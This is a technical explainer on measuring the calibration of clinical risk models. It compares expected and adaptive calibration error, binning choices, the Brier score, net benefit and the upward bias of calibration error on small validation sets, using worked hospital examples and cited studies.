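# Expected and adaptive calibration error for clinical risk models, and the effect of averaging over models

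## What it means for a clinical risk model to be calibrated

A clinical risk model gives each patient a probability of a defined yes-or-no event, such as death in hospital. The model is calibrated if about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event, and the same holds at other predicted risks. Researchers often summarize miscalibration in one number, and two common choices are the expected calibration error (ECE) and the adaptive calibration error (ACE). To compute either one, they sort patients into groups by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with the share of patients who had the event. These measures also help researchers judge whether predictions improve when they train several versions of a model and average the results.

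Researchers check calibration on a validation set of patients whose outcomes are known and whose data were not used to fit the model. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) check the ADNEX model, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The validation set has 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

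### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is the extent to which patients who have the event get higher predicted risks than patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. The AUROC depends only on how the predicted risks rank patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then have a predicted risk above 1%.

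A model can just as easily have calibration without discrimination. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory by Gopalan and Hu (2025), notes that a model that assigns every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated. Such a model is useless for choosing whom to treat because it cannot distinguish between patients.

Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk show that a model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a validation of both in 2 million patients. NICE Framingham was, if anything, slightly better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2-2011, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

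### Four levels of calibration

A risk model can be calibrated in a stricter or looser sense. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sets out four levels of calibration, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What has to hold | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | Observed-to-expected ratio of 1 |
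| Weak | In addition, predicted risks are on average neither too extreme nor too modest | Calibration slope of 1 |
| Moderate | Among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk | Calibration curve on the diagonal |
| Strong | The event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values | Event rate for each combination, where there are enough patients |

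The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events in the validation set divided by the sum of the predicted risks. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 8% for each of 1,000 patients and 30% for each of another 1,000. The predicted risks sum to 80 + 300 = 380 expected events. If 120 patients in the first group and 340 in the second have the event, the ratio is 460/380, or 1.21, and the model underestimates risk overall. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23 in its validation set.

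The calibration slope comes from a small logistic regression on the validation set:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here Y is 1 for a patient who has the event and 0 otherwise, and b is the slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are overconfident, or too spread out towards 0 and 1, while a slope above 1 means they are underconfident, or too close to the average risk. To check whether predictions are too high or too low overall, analysts fix b at 1 and estimate only a. This estimate, called the calibration intercept, should be 0.

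Overfitting is a common cause of a low slope. In one simulated example, Van Calster and colleagues fitted a logistic regression of the correct form to 100 patients and found a slope of 0.80 in 10,000 new patients. A model fitted to 10,000 patients had a slope of 1.00. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval that includes 1, so its miscalibration is mainly in the overall level of its predicted risks and much less in their spread.

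A logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood is always weakly calibrated on its own development data, even if the model is wrong. The 2016 paper includes a simulation of a model that omits a strong interaction between two predictors. The model's calibration intercept and slope are perfect on the development data, but a flexible calibration curve departs from the diagonal.

Strong calibration is unattainable in practice. Four predictors with three values each give 81 combinations. In the simulations, the event rates of individual combinations were still scattered around the diagonal with 10,000 patients for development and 10,000 for validation, and they lined up only when each set had 10 million. With a continuous predictor such as age, most combinations occur only once.

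Moderate calibration is what most people mean by calibration, and it is the level that ECE and ACE address. It describes groups of patients with the same predicted risk. Patients with a predicted risk of 25% may include some whose risk is 15% and others whose risk is 35%, and the model can still be moderately calibrated if their average risk is 25%.

It is not an easy standard either. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and fitted several kinds of model. Weak calibration required a mean risk within one percentage point of the truth, and an intercept and slope within 0.1 of their targets. With 3,000 development patients and an event rate of 10%, a penalised logistic regression met these criteria in roughly three quarters of samples. Moderate calibration required, in addition,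 an average gap of at most 1.5 percentage points. Only one model, in one scenario with a 30% event rate, managed that in 80% of samples. (The limits on the mean risk and the average gap were tighter at an event rate of 3%.)

### The calibration plot

A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed event rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Events are more frequent than predicted where the curve is above the diagonal and less frequent where it is below. An overconfident model's curve is typically above the diagonal at low risks and below it at high risks.

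To draw the calibration curve, an analyst can split the patients into groups, often ten of equal size, and plot each group's event rate against its average prediction. The analyst can also fit a smooth curve to the individual outcomes, for example by local regression. With both methods, nearly all of the curve for ADNEX lay above the diagonal, so the model underestimated risk across almost the whole range. An average of absolute gaps would not show whether the model overestimated or underestimated risk, or at which predicted risks, as the plot does.

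### True calibration error

Averaging the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal over patients gives the quantity that ECE and ACE try to estimate. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, use the name true calibration error for it. In its absolute-value form it is

true calibration error = E | P(Y = 1 | predicted risk) − predicted risk |,

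where E is the average over the whole population from which the patients come. In the invented example above, if the observed rates are also the population rates, the gaps are 12% − 8% and 34% − 30%, and the true calibration error is 0.04. As Roelofs and colleagues stress, the result depends on the distribution of predictions as well as on the calibration curve. A hospital with more patients in a badly calibrated range of risk will therefore have a larger error, even with an identical curve.

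The names vary between fields, which causes some confusion. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) refers to the true integrated calibration index (ICI), the usual term in medical statistics. Gopalan and Hu call the population quantity the "expected calibration error". A more convenient usage, as in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), reserves that name for the estimate from grouped data.

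Analysts cannot compute the true calibration error directly from a validation set, because it depends on P(Y = 1 | predicted risk), the event rate among patients with exactly the same prediction. Most models produce nearly continuous risks, so there may be only one patient at 8.31% and one at 8.34%, each with an outcome of 0 or 1. Averaging the absolute difference between each patient's prediction and outcome does not solve the problem. If everyone has a true and predicted risk of 10%, that average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, although the calibration error is zero. Analysts therefore pool patients with similar predictions, by grouping or smoothing, and the estimate then also depends on the pooling method and on sampling noise.

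Pooling patients with similar predicted risks assumes that the event rate changes gradually with the predicted risk. Gopalan and Hu give an example where this assumption fails. Half the population always has the event and half never does, so a prediction of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated. Changing the predictions to 50.1% for those who will have the event and 49.9% for those who will not raises the true calibration error from 0 to 0.499. With equal-width groups, the estimated error would be about 0 if the number of groups were odd, because both kinds of patient would fall in the same group, and about 0.5 if it were even, because they would be separated. Clinical data are rarely this extreme, but the example shows that adding more patients does not always make the estimate reliable.

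### What a miscalibrated risk does at a 10% threshold

Clinicians who use ADNEX often choose between advanced and conservative surgery with a risk threshold of 10%. This means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets one.

Under the same threshold, the patients to whom the invented model gives a risk of 8% go untreated. But 12% of them have the event, so treating all 1,000 would have meant 880 unnecessary treatments and 120 needed ones, or 7.3 to one. That is within the accepted nine to one, so they should have been treated. The error in the other group is also four percentage points, but it doesn't change the decision because 30% and 34% are both far above the threshold. Overestimating risk can also do harm. If patients with an event rate of 8% had a predicted risk of 12%, they would be treated, with 11.5 unnecessary treatments for each needed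 one.

Net benefit at a threshold t is the share of patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 10%, the invented model has a net benefit of 0.133 and treating everybody has 0.144, so the patients would have been better off if their doctors had treated everybody instead of using the model. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model has a higher net benefit than treating everybody exactly when the event rate among patients below the threshold is lower than the threshold. It has a higher net benefit than treating nobody exactly when the event rate among patients above the threshold is higher than the threshold.

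Van Calster and colleagues proved in 2016 that a moderately calibrated model does, in expectation, no worse than either default of treating everyone or treating no one. Weak calibration doesn't guarantee this. Moderate calibration is sufficient but not necessary. ADNEX, for example, clearly underestimates risk but still meets both of Hoessly's conditions at a 10% threshold. Of the 316 women with a predicted risk below 10%, 20 (6.3%) had a malignant tumour, compared with 414 (72%) of the 578 women above it.

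Calibration error also limits how much a person can lose by acting on a model's predictions. Gopalan and Hu consider every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, and ask how much a person can lose by taking the predictions at face value instead of making the best possible use of them. The largest such loss is between the square of the true calibration error and twice that error, so for an error of 0.04 it is between 0.0016 and 0.08. The loss at a particular threshold depends on which patients have the wrong predicted risks.

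### Proper scores

A proper score is a measure whose expected value is best when the predictions are the true probabilities. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, is one, and lower values are better. It is tempting to read a low Brier score as evidence of good calibration. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, explains why this is a mistake. For a patient with true risk q and predicted risk p, the expected score is

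(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is chance in the outcome, which no model can remove, and it is usually much larger than the first. In Hoessly's simulations, a model for osteoporosis with every risk ten percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064, while a perfect model for smoking had 0.168, because osteoporosis is rarer.

Comparing models on the same patients avoids that problem, but the Brier score still mixes two properties. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) splits it into a calibration term, the average squared gap between the prediction and the event rate at that prediction, and a refinement term, which is smaller when the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. For the invented model, the terms are 0.0016 and 0.165, a total of about 0.167. Predicting the average risk of 23% for all 2,000 patients gives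 a calibration term of zero and a total of 0.177. The invented model is miscalibrated but has the better Brier score, even though it leads to worse decisions at a 10% threshold.

Calibration error cannot distinguish a model that gives every patient their true risk from an uninformative one that gives everyone the average risk, because in the whole population it is zero for both. On a finite sample, it can even be lower for the uninformative model. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probability of every case gets an empirical calibration error of at least 1/3, while one who always answers 50% gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

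## How expected and adaptive calibration error are computed

To compute ECE or ACE, an analyst groups the patients in the validation set into bins by predicted risk, then finds the absolute difference between the average predicted risk and the event rate in each bin. The calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of patients in each bin.

ECE uses bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on up to 1:

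ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |o − p|,

where n is the number of patients in the bin, o is their event rate, p is their average predicted risk, and N is the number of patients in the whole validation set. Empty bins contribute nothing.

ACE uses bins that each hold the same number of patients. With R bins, each has a weight of 1/R:

ACE = (1/R) × sum over bins of |o − p|.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the two measures therefore differ only in where the bin edges lie. If N is not a multiple of R, some bins hold one more patient than others, so *Let the Experts Speak* (2025) keeps the weights in the formula. That paper predicts survival, so it computes the error at each of 100 time points, using ten equal-count bins, and reweights the patients to account for those who left follow-up early.

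Equal-width bins have the same edges for every model and hospital. But when the event is rare, most patients have a predicted risk below 10% and fall into a single bin. Equal-count bins are narrower where more patients have similar predicted risks.

### Where the two measures come from

Later papers usually credit ECE to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which introduced a method for recalibrating yes-or-no predictions. Its formula compares the event rate with the average prediction in each of ten bins. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues wrote only that they sorted and partitioned the predictions, not whether the bins had equal widths or equal counts. Their earlier paper, *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), used the same measure and listed the bins as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, so equal width is the natural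 reading. For one of their data sets, they predicted death or serious complications in patients with community-acquired pneumonia and tested the predictions on 600 of them.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied ECE to networks that choose among many classes. They binned only the probability of the chosen class, using 15 bins of equal width, and compared it with how often the choice was correct. For one image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3% after temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant before turning them into probabilities.

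ACE comes from Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. Image networks are usually very confident, so most of their top probabilities are close to 1. With 10 to 20 equal-width bins, one or two bins typically determine most of the ECE. Nixon and colleagues proposed equal-count bins to spread the predictions out, and they included the probability of every class as well as the chosen one. With K classes and R bins per class, their formula is

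ACE = (1/(K × R)) × sum over classes and bins of |o − p|.

A yes-or-no outcome has two classes, "event" and "no event". Their bins mirror each other and have the same gaps, so the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

### One model in two hospitals

Suppose a model has the same predicted risks in two hospitals, with 1,000 patients in each, but the outcomes differ.

| Predicted risk | Patients in each hospital | Events in hospital A | Events in hospital B |
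|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 6 (3%) | 2 (1%) |
| 3% | 200 | 8 (4%) | 6 (3%) |
| 5% | 200 | 8 (4%) | 10 (5%) |
| 9% | 200 | 14 (7%) | 18 (9%) |
| 14% | 100 | 14 (14%) | 24 (24%) |
| 50% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |

With ten equal-width bins, the 800 patients with predicted risks below 10% fall in the first bin. In hospital A, their average predicted risk is 4.5% and they have 36 events, which is also 4.5%, so the bin's gap is zero. The model underestimates risk in the 1% and 3% groups and overestimates it in the 5% and 9% groups, but these errors cancel. The patients at 14% also have a gap of zero. Only the 100 patients at 50% contribute, with a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010.

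Five equal-count bins hold 200 patients each. Each of the four low-risk groups now has its own bin, with gaps of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The last bin combines the patients at 14% and 50%. Their average predicted risk is 32% and their event rate is 74/200, or 37%, so the gap is 0.05. The ACE is (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05)/5 = 0.022.

In hospital B, the model's predictions are exactly right for the low-risk groups, but it underestimates risk by ten percentage points in the group with a predicted risk of 14% and overestimates it by ten in the group with a predicted risk of 50%. Equal-width bins keep these two groups apart, so the ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.020. Equal-count bins combine them into one bin, where the average prediction is 32% and the observed rate is also 32% (64 events among 200 patients), so the ACE is zero.

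| Measure | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| ACE, five equal-count bins | 0.022 | 0 |
| Average gap with a separate bin for each predicted risk | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The model is better calibrated in hospital A according to ECE, but in hospital B according to ACE. The last row shows that its calibration is almost equal in the two hospitals, and that each measure misses errors where its bins are wide.

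Overestimates and underestimates in the same bin can cancel, so the ECE can be much smaller than the individual errors. Nixon and colleagues constructed an example that corresponds to 450 patients with a predicted risk of 48%, all of whom have the event, and 550 with a predicted risk of 42%, none of whom do. All 1,000 patients fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, where the average prediction is 44.7% and the event rate is 45%, so the ECE is 0.003. Ten equal-count bins would separate the two groups almost completely and give an ACE of 0.42.

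A model's errors at different hospitals can cancel in the same way when their patients are pooled. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* tests a cancer classifier on tissue images from several centres. It avoids this cancellation by computing the error separately for each held-out part of the data and then averaging the results.

### Which probability goes into the bins

For a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst can bin patients by either the predicted risk of the event, as Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues did, or the probability of the predicted class, as Guo and colleagues did. The second method puts a patient with a 10% risk in the same bin as a patient with a 90% risk, because the predicted class has a probability of 90% for both, although it is "no event" for the first patient and "event" for the second.

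Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 10% and 20 of them have the event, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 90% and all of them have it. The model underestimates risk by ten percentage points in both groups, so the ECE for the event probability is 0.10. But the predicted class is correct for 80 patients in the first group and 100 in the second, or 90% overall, which matches the model's 90% confidence in that class, so the ECE for the predicted class is zero. The predicted-class ECE does detect overconfidence. If the event rates were 20% and 80%, the predicted class would be correct for only 80% of patients in each group, and both versions of the ECE would be 0.10.

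If every predicted risk is below 50%, as with many clinical models for rare events, the choice makes almost no difference. The predicted class is then "no event" for everyone and its probability is one minus the risk, so each gap stays the same size. The choice matters for models whose risks extend well above 50%, such as the ADNEX model for ovarian tumours.

Mixing the two versions can make the calibration error badly wrong. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) defines the population quantity correctly, but its estimation formula compares the accuracy of the predicted class with the average probability of the event. In hospital A, the 800 low-risk patients have an average risk of 4.5%, and the prediction "no event" is correct for 95.5% of them. With the printed formula, the gap for this group would be 0.91, and the total error would be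 0.81 instead of 0.010.

Papers use the word "accuracy" in two senses, which probably adds to the confusion. In *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery*, which reports both ECE and ACE for yes-or-no outcomes, the accuracy of a bin is the fraction of positives, or event rate. In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, which is about assigning codes to clinical documents, it is the share of predicted classes that are correct.

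### How many bins, and where their edges lie

Splitting a bin never lowers the error on a given data set, because positive and negative gaps that cancelled within it may then count separately. With a single bin, the error is the difference between the overall event rate and the average predicted risk. In hospital A that difference is 11% − 10%, or 0.010. The ECE with ten equal-width bins is the same, so it adds nothing to a check of mean calibration. With 20 equal-width bins, the ECE rises to 0.022.

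The ECE can also depend on which bin includes predictions that lie exactly on an edge. The figure of 0.022 comes from putting a risk of 5% in the bin from 5% to 10%. In the formula of Guo and colleagues, each bin includes its upper edge instead, so patients with that risk would move to the bin below and the ECE would be 0.018. Going from 10 bins to 15 moves most of the edges rather than just splitting the old bins, so it can raise or lower the error.

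More bins also mean fewer patients in each, which makes the event rates noisier and tends to increase the error. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined the trade-off for three models that classify clinical conditions from several types of data. The overall ECE changed moderately with the number of bins, but the main finding, that the error was larger for the positive class than for the negative class, held for every number tried.

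Equal-count bins are ambiguous when many patients share the same predicted risk, as they do with simple points-based scores and small decision trees. Ten equal-count bins in hospital A would split each group of 200 into two bins of 100, and the order of the patients in the data file would determine which bin each patient falls in. If the events in each group divide evenly, the ACE is 0.022. If all six events in the 1% group land in the same bin, it is 0.024.

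Tied predictions can also make equal-width and equal-count results differ a lot. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked language models to state their confidence in answers to a multiple-choice test on a scale from 0 to 100, and the values clustered on a few numbers. For the same GPT-5.2 answers, the error was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-count bins. On a scale from 0 to 20, the values were more evenly spread and the two results typically differed by less than 0.01.

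### Absolute or squared gaps

Some analysts square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root of the average, which gives more weight to large gaps. In hospital A, this changes which of the two measures is larger. With absolute gaps, the equal-width error is 0.010 and the equal-count error is 0.022. With squared gaps, they are 0.032 and 0.026, because the equal-width bins keep the gap of 0.10 at a predicted risk of 50%, while the equal-count bins average it down to 0.05.

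Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues also defined a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. It is 0.10 in hospital A with equal-width bins. Because a single bin determines its value, the maximum calibration error is very sensitive to noise when that bin has few patients.

All of these versions measure gaps in percentage points. In hospital A, patients with a predicted risk of 1% have an event rate of 3%, three times the prediction, but this gap counts only as much as an event rate of 52% among patients with a predicted risk of 50%. Nixon and colleagues point out that for rare events, the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 may matter far more than the difference between 0.3 and 0.301.

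### The same name for different measures

Clinical papers use the name ECE inconsistently. *MedML*, which predicts hospital admission and severe illness in children with COVID-19, uses ten equal-width bins of the event probability, as in the definition above. *Probability calibration-based prediction of recurrence rate* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports an "ECE" for models that predict whether a lymphoma will return within three years. But this "ECE" is an ACE, because it is the unweighted average of the gaps across bins with similar numbers of patients.

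Fan and colleagues tested each model on 170 of their 510 patients and repeated this with 500 random splits. The median error was 8.5% for logistic regression and 15.7% for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the predictors as independent. Comparing these figures with an ECE computed with equal-width bins at another hospital would mix differences between the models with differences between the bins.

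*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* also uses the name ECE for a measure with 15 equal-count bins. It uses equal-count bins because equal-width bins at high predicted probabilities can be empty when one outcome is much less common than the other. The paper also reports the calibration slope and intercept because they don't depend on bins.

Equal-count versions are also called "equal-mass ECE", "adaptive ECE" and "AECE". ACE can also stand for "average calibration error", which *h-calibration* (2025) defines as an unweighted average of the gaps over equal-width bins. In hospital A, only three of the ten bins contain patients, with gaps of 0, 0 and 0.10. Averaging over those three gives 0.033, although all of the error comes from a tenth of the patients. The formula as written divides by all ten bins, which gives 0.010.

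### Models with many diagnoses

Some clinical models give a probability for each of many diagnoses. If an analyst bins only the highest of these probabilities for each patient, the resulting error doesn't measure calibration for the other diagnoses. Nixon and colleagues note that a physician may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease.

One solution is to treat each diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no outcome, compute its error, and average over diagnoses. Nixon and colleagues call the result static calibration error when the bins have equal width. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) lists the same formula as classwise ECE. With equal-count bins, the result is the full version of ACE.

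Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, averaged the ECE over five diagnostic categories, such as normal and myocardial infarction, of which a patient could have several at once. The average was 0.124 on 2,158 recordings from the database used for development, and 0.210 on 15,931 recordings from a hospital in Ningbo, China. The largest errors in Ningbo were for myocardial infarction and hypertrophy, the two rarest categories there. An unweighted average counts these as much as the common categories, which is useful if the rare diagnoses matter clinically, but it doesn't show which diagnoses have the largest errors.

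Averaging works less well when there are many diagnoses and each patient has exactly one. The probabilities for a patient then sum to 1, so with 100 diagnoses the average probability is 0.01. Most predictions are close to zero and nearly correct, and they outweigh the rest in the average.

The calibration error averaged over K diagnoses cannot exceed 2/K. The error for one diagnosis is at most its average predicted probability plus the share of patients who have it. Over all K diagnoses, the average probabilities and the shares each sum to 1, so the errors sum to at most 2. With 100 diagnoses, the maximum average is 0.02. A model that is completely certain of one diagnosis for every patient and always wrong has an ECE of 1 for the predicted class, the worst possible value, but an ECE of only 0.02 when averaged over 100 diagnoses.

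Equal-count bins add to the problem. Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have a particular diagnosis, and the model identifies them fairly well. With ten bins of 100 patients, the top bin contains nearly everyone with a substantial predicted probability, along with many patients whose probability is close to zero. The other nine bins have tiny gaps. The top bin has a weight of only a tenth, and errors within it can cancel out. The same thing happens with a single rare event, such as a complication that affects 2% of patients. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that equal-count bins can become too wide where predictions are sparse.

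Thresholding deals with the near-zero predictions by leaving out every prediction below a small value such as 0.01 or 0.001. The remaining bins then cover the range where the predicted probability makes a diagnosis plausible. In medicine, this can exclude the model's most dangerous mistake. If a group of patients has a predicted probability of 0.5% for a disease that 5% of them turn out to have, a threshold of 0.01 removes the whole group from the calculation.

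### How the choice of measure reorders methods

Nixon and colleagues tested how much these choices matter in practice. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and recalibrated it with eight different methods. They then ranked the methods with 32 versions of calibration error, which cover every combination of five choices:

- equal-width or equal-count bins
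- the predicted class only, or all classes
- classes pooled or binned separately
- no threshold, or a threshold of 0.01
- absolute or squared gaps

The table gives the ranks of five of the methods under five of the versions, all of which use absolute gaps. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function from predictions to outcomes. Histogram binning replaces each prediction with the observed rate in its bin, and vector scaling adjusts the network's raw output for each class separately.

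| Method | ECE, predicted class | Same, with equal-count bins | All classes, equal-width bins | ACE, all classes | ACE with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Isotonic regression | 5 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Histogram binning, bootstrap version | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Histogram binning, separate for each class | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

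Changing from equal-width to equal-count bins moves temperature scaling from first place to fifth when the error is computed from only the predicted class. When it is computed from all classes, the same change only swaps the third and fourth of the eight methods, while thresholding moves isotonic regression from last place to third. The type of bin therefore affects which method looks best, but on these data other choices often mattered more.

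The ranks probably exaggerate the differences between methods, because they don't show the size of the gaps and some of the errors were small. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, ordinary histogram binning had an ECE of 0.007, and the version with separate bins for each class had 0.013. When Nixon and colleagues computed the error separately for each class, the order reversed, with 0.021 for ordinary binning and 0.019 for the version with separate bins. Differences of this size could be partly noise.

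They also tested whether the ranking of methods stayed the same when the number of bins changed from 10 to 20, 30, 40 or 50. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.59 for equal-count versions and 0.37 for equal-width versions. This is their main evidence for recommending equal-count bins. The average was 0.60 for versions that included all classes and 0.36 for those that used only the predicted class. The evidence for their recommendation to square the gaps is weaker. Squared versions agreed better with other measures on CIFAR-10, but their rankings were less stable when the number of bins changed.

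In another experiment, ECE was lower when models were tuned with equal-width bins, the kind ECE itself uses. Nixon and colleagues chose the constant for temperature scaling by minimising each version of the error in turn, and then computed ECE. On the ImageNet photographs, the average ECE was 0.032 after tuning with equal-width versions and 0.048 after tuning with equal-count versions. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.010 and 0.018, but a separate control measure was almost the same, at 0.0035 and 0.0034. A low ECE is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration if the developers used ECE to adjust the model.

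These results come from image networks with ten or more classes and very confident predictions. A clinical model for one yes-or-no event often predicts less extreme risks, and an analyst who uses the event probability doesn't have to choose between the predicted class and all classes. The analyst still has to choose between equal-width and equal-count bins, so *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), an audit of risk models on simulated patients with 16 clinical prediction tasks, computes the error with both and checks how well the results agree.

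## Why both errors come out too high on small validation sets

A validation set is a sample, so the event rate in each bin differs by chance from the rate in the whole population. ECE and ACE measure these differences as miscalibration, so even a perfectly calibrated model has an error above zero, and this error can be large on a small validation set. Within a wide bin, overestimates and underestimates of risk can cancel out, which lowers the measured error.

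### How the absolute value turns noise into error

Suppose a bin holds 20 patients, each with a true and predicted risk of 10%. On average two of them have the event, but one sample may have one event (5%) and another three (15%). The gaps between the observed event rate and the predicted risk are then −5 and +5 percentage points, which cancel in an average over many samples, but their absolute values don't. Exactly two patients have the event in only 29% of samples, and the absolute gap is above zero in all the others. It averages 5.1 points, even though every predicted risk equals the true risk.

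Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution of gaps onto the positive half. If the estimated gap in a bin has a normal distribution around the true gap e, with standard error σ, the average absolute gap is

σ × √(2/π) × exp(−e² / 2σ²) + e × [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the true gap is zero, the second term vanishes and the first is √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.80 times the standard error.

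The bias is the difference between this average and the true absolute gap. It falls quickly as the true gap grows. It is 0.80 standard errors when the true gap is zero, 0.40 when the gap is half a standard error, 0.17 when it is one and 0.02 when it is two. Well-calibrated models therefore have the most inflated errors. Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with two points on a calibration curve, both with a standard error of about 0.03. The average estimate is 0.025 where the true gap is 0.010, and 0.047 where the true gap is 0.045.

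Calibration error also comes out too high when a smooth curve replaces the bins. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute gap between the predicted risks and a smoothed calibration curve, and that curve also departs from the diagonal by chance. Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated models, whose true ICI is zero, on validation sets of 250 to 4,000 patients. The average ICI was 0.0245 when the curve was fitted with local regression, 0.0230 with splines and 0.0184 with a generalised additive model.

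An ordinary bootstrap confidence interval has the same bias. To compute one, the analyst repeatedly draws patients from the validation set with replacement and recalculates the error. Resampling adds more chance gaps, which shift the interval upwards. The interval also never includes zero, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the average calibration error that a perfectly calibrated model would show on a validation set of a given size. With B equal-count bins and n patients, each bin holds n/B patients. If their risk is p, the standard error of the event rate in a bin is √(p(1 − p)B/n). The absolute gap in each bin averages about 0.80 times this, and ACE is the mean of those gaps, so

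noise floor ≈ 0.80 × √(p(1 − p)B/n).

If the risk differs between bins, the floor is the average of this expression over the bins.

The table gives the floor when every patient has a risk very close to 10%. The last column applies if all the predictions are just below 10%, so they fall in a single equal-width bin.

| Patients | Patients per equal-count bin | ACE floor, ten bins | ECE floor, all patients in one bin |
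|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

These figures come from the exact binomial distribution. For 200 patients the formula gives 0.054, which is slightly too high because the normal approximation is rough with only 20 patients per bin.

Halving the floor takes four times as many patients. In this example, lowering the ACE floor to 0.01 would take about 5,700 patients, and lowering it to 0.005 would take about 23,000.

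### Fixed cut-offs

Some clinical papers judge calibration by a fixed ECE threshold. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure* (Volpi e Silva, Nogueira-Pileggi and colleagues, 2026) predicts heart failure from Brazilian outpatient records and treats an ECE below 0.05 as a sign of high calibration accuracy. On a validation set of 200 patients with risks near 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would fail that test about six times in ten with ten equal-count bins.

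Volpi e Silva and colleagues used validation sets of 20,000 and 17,041 patients, which are large enough that noise is not the problem. With ten bins, noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an average ECE of at most about 0.007, and they found ECEs of 0.01 to 0.02. But a low ECE at one event rate is weak evidence of good calibration at another. Half the patients in the smaller set had heart failure, and they also tested the model on a group of 8,716 patients in which only 2% had heart failure. They reported a Brier score of 0.189 for that group and called the calibration acceptable, although predicting 2% for everyone would have scored 0.02. A Brier score that high is possible only if the average predicted risk was at least 16%, so the ECE in that group was at least 0.14, whatever the bins.

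The same cut-off can also be far too lenient. If 4% of patients have an event, a model that gives everyone a risk of zero has an ECE of 0.04 and passes.

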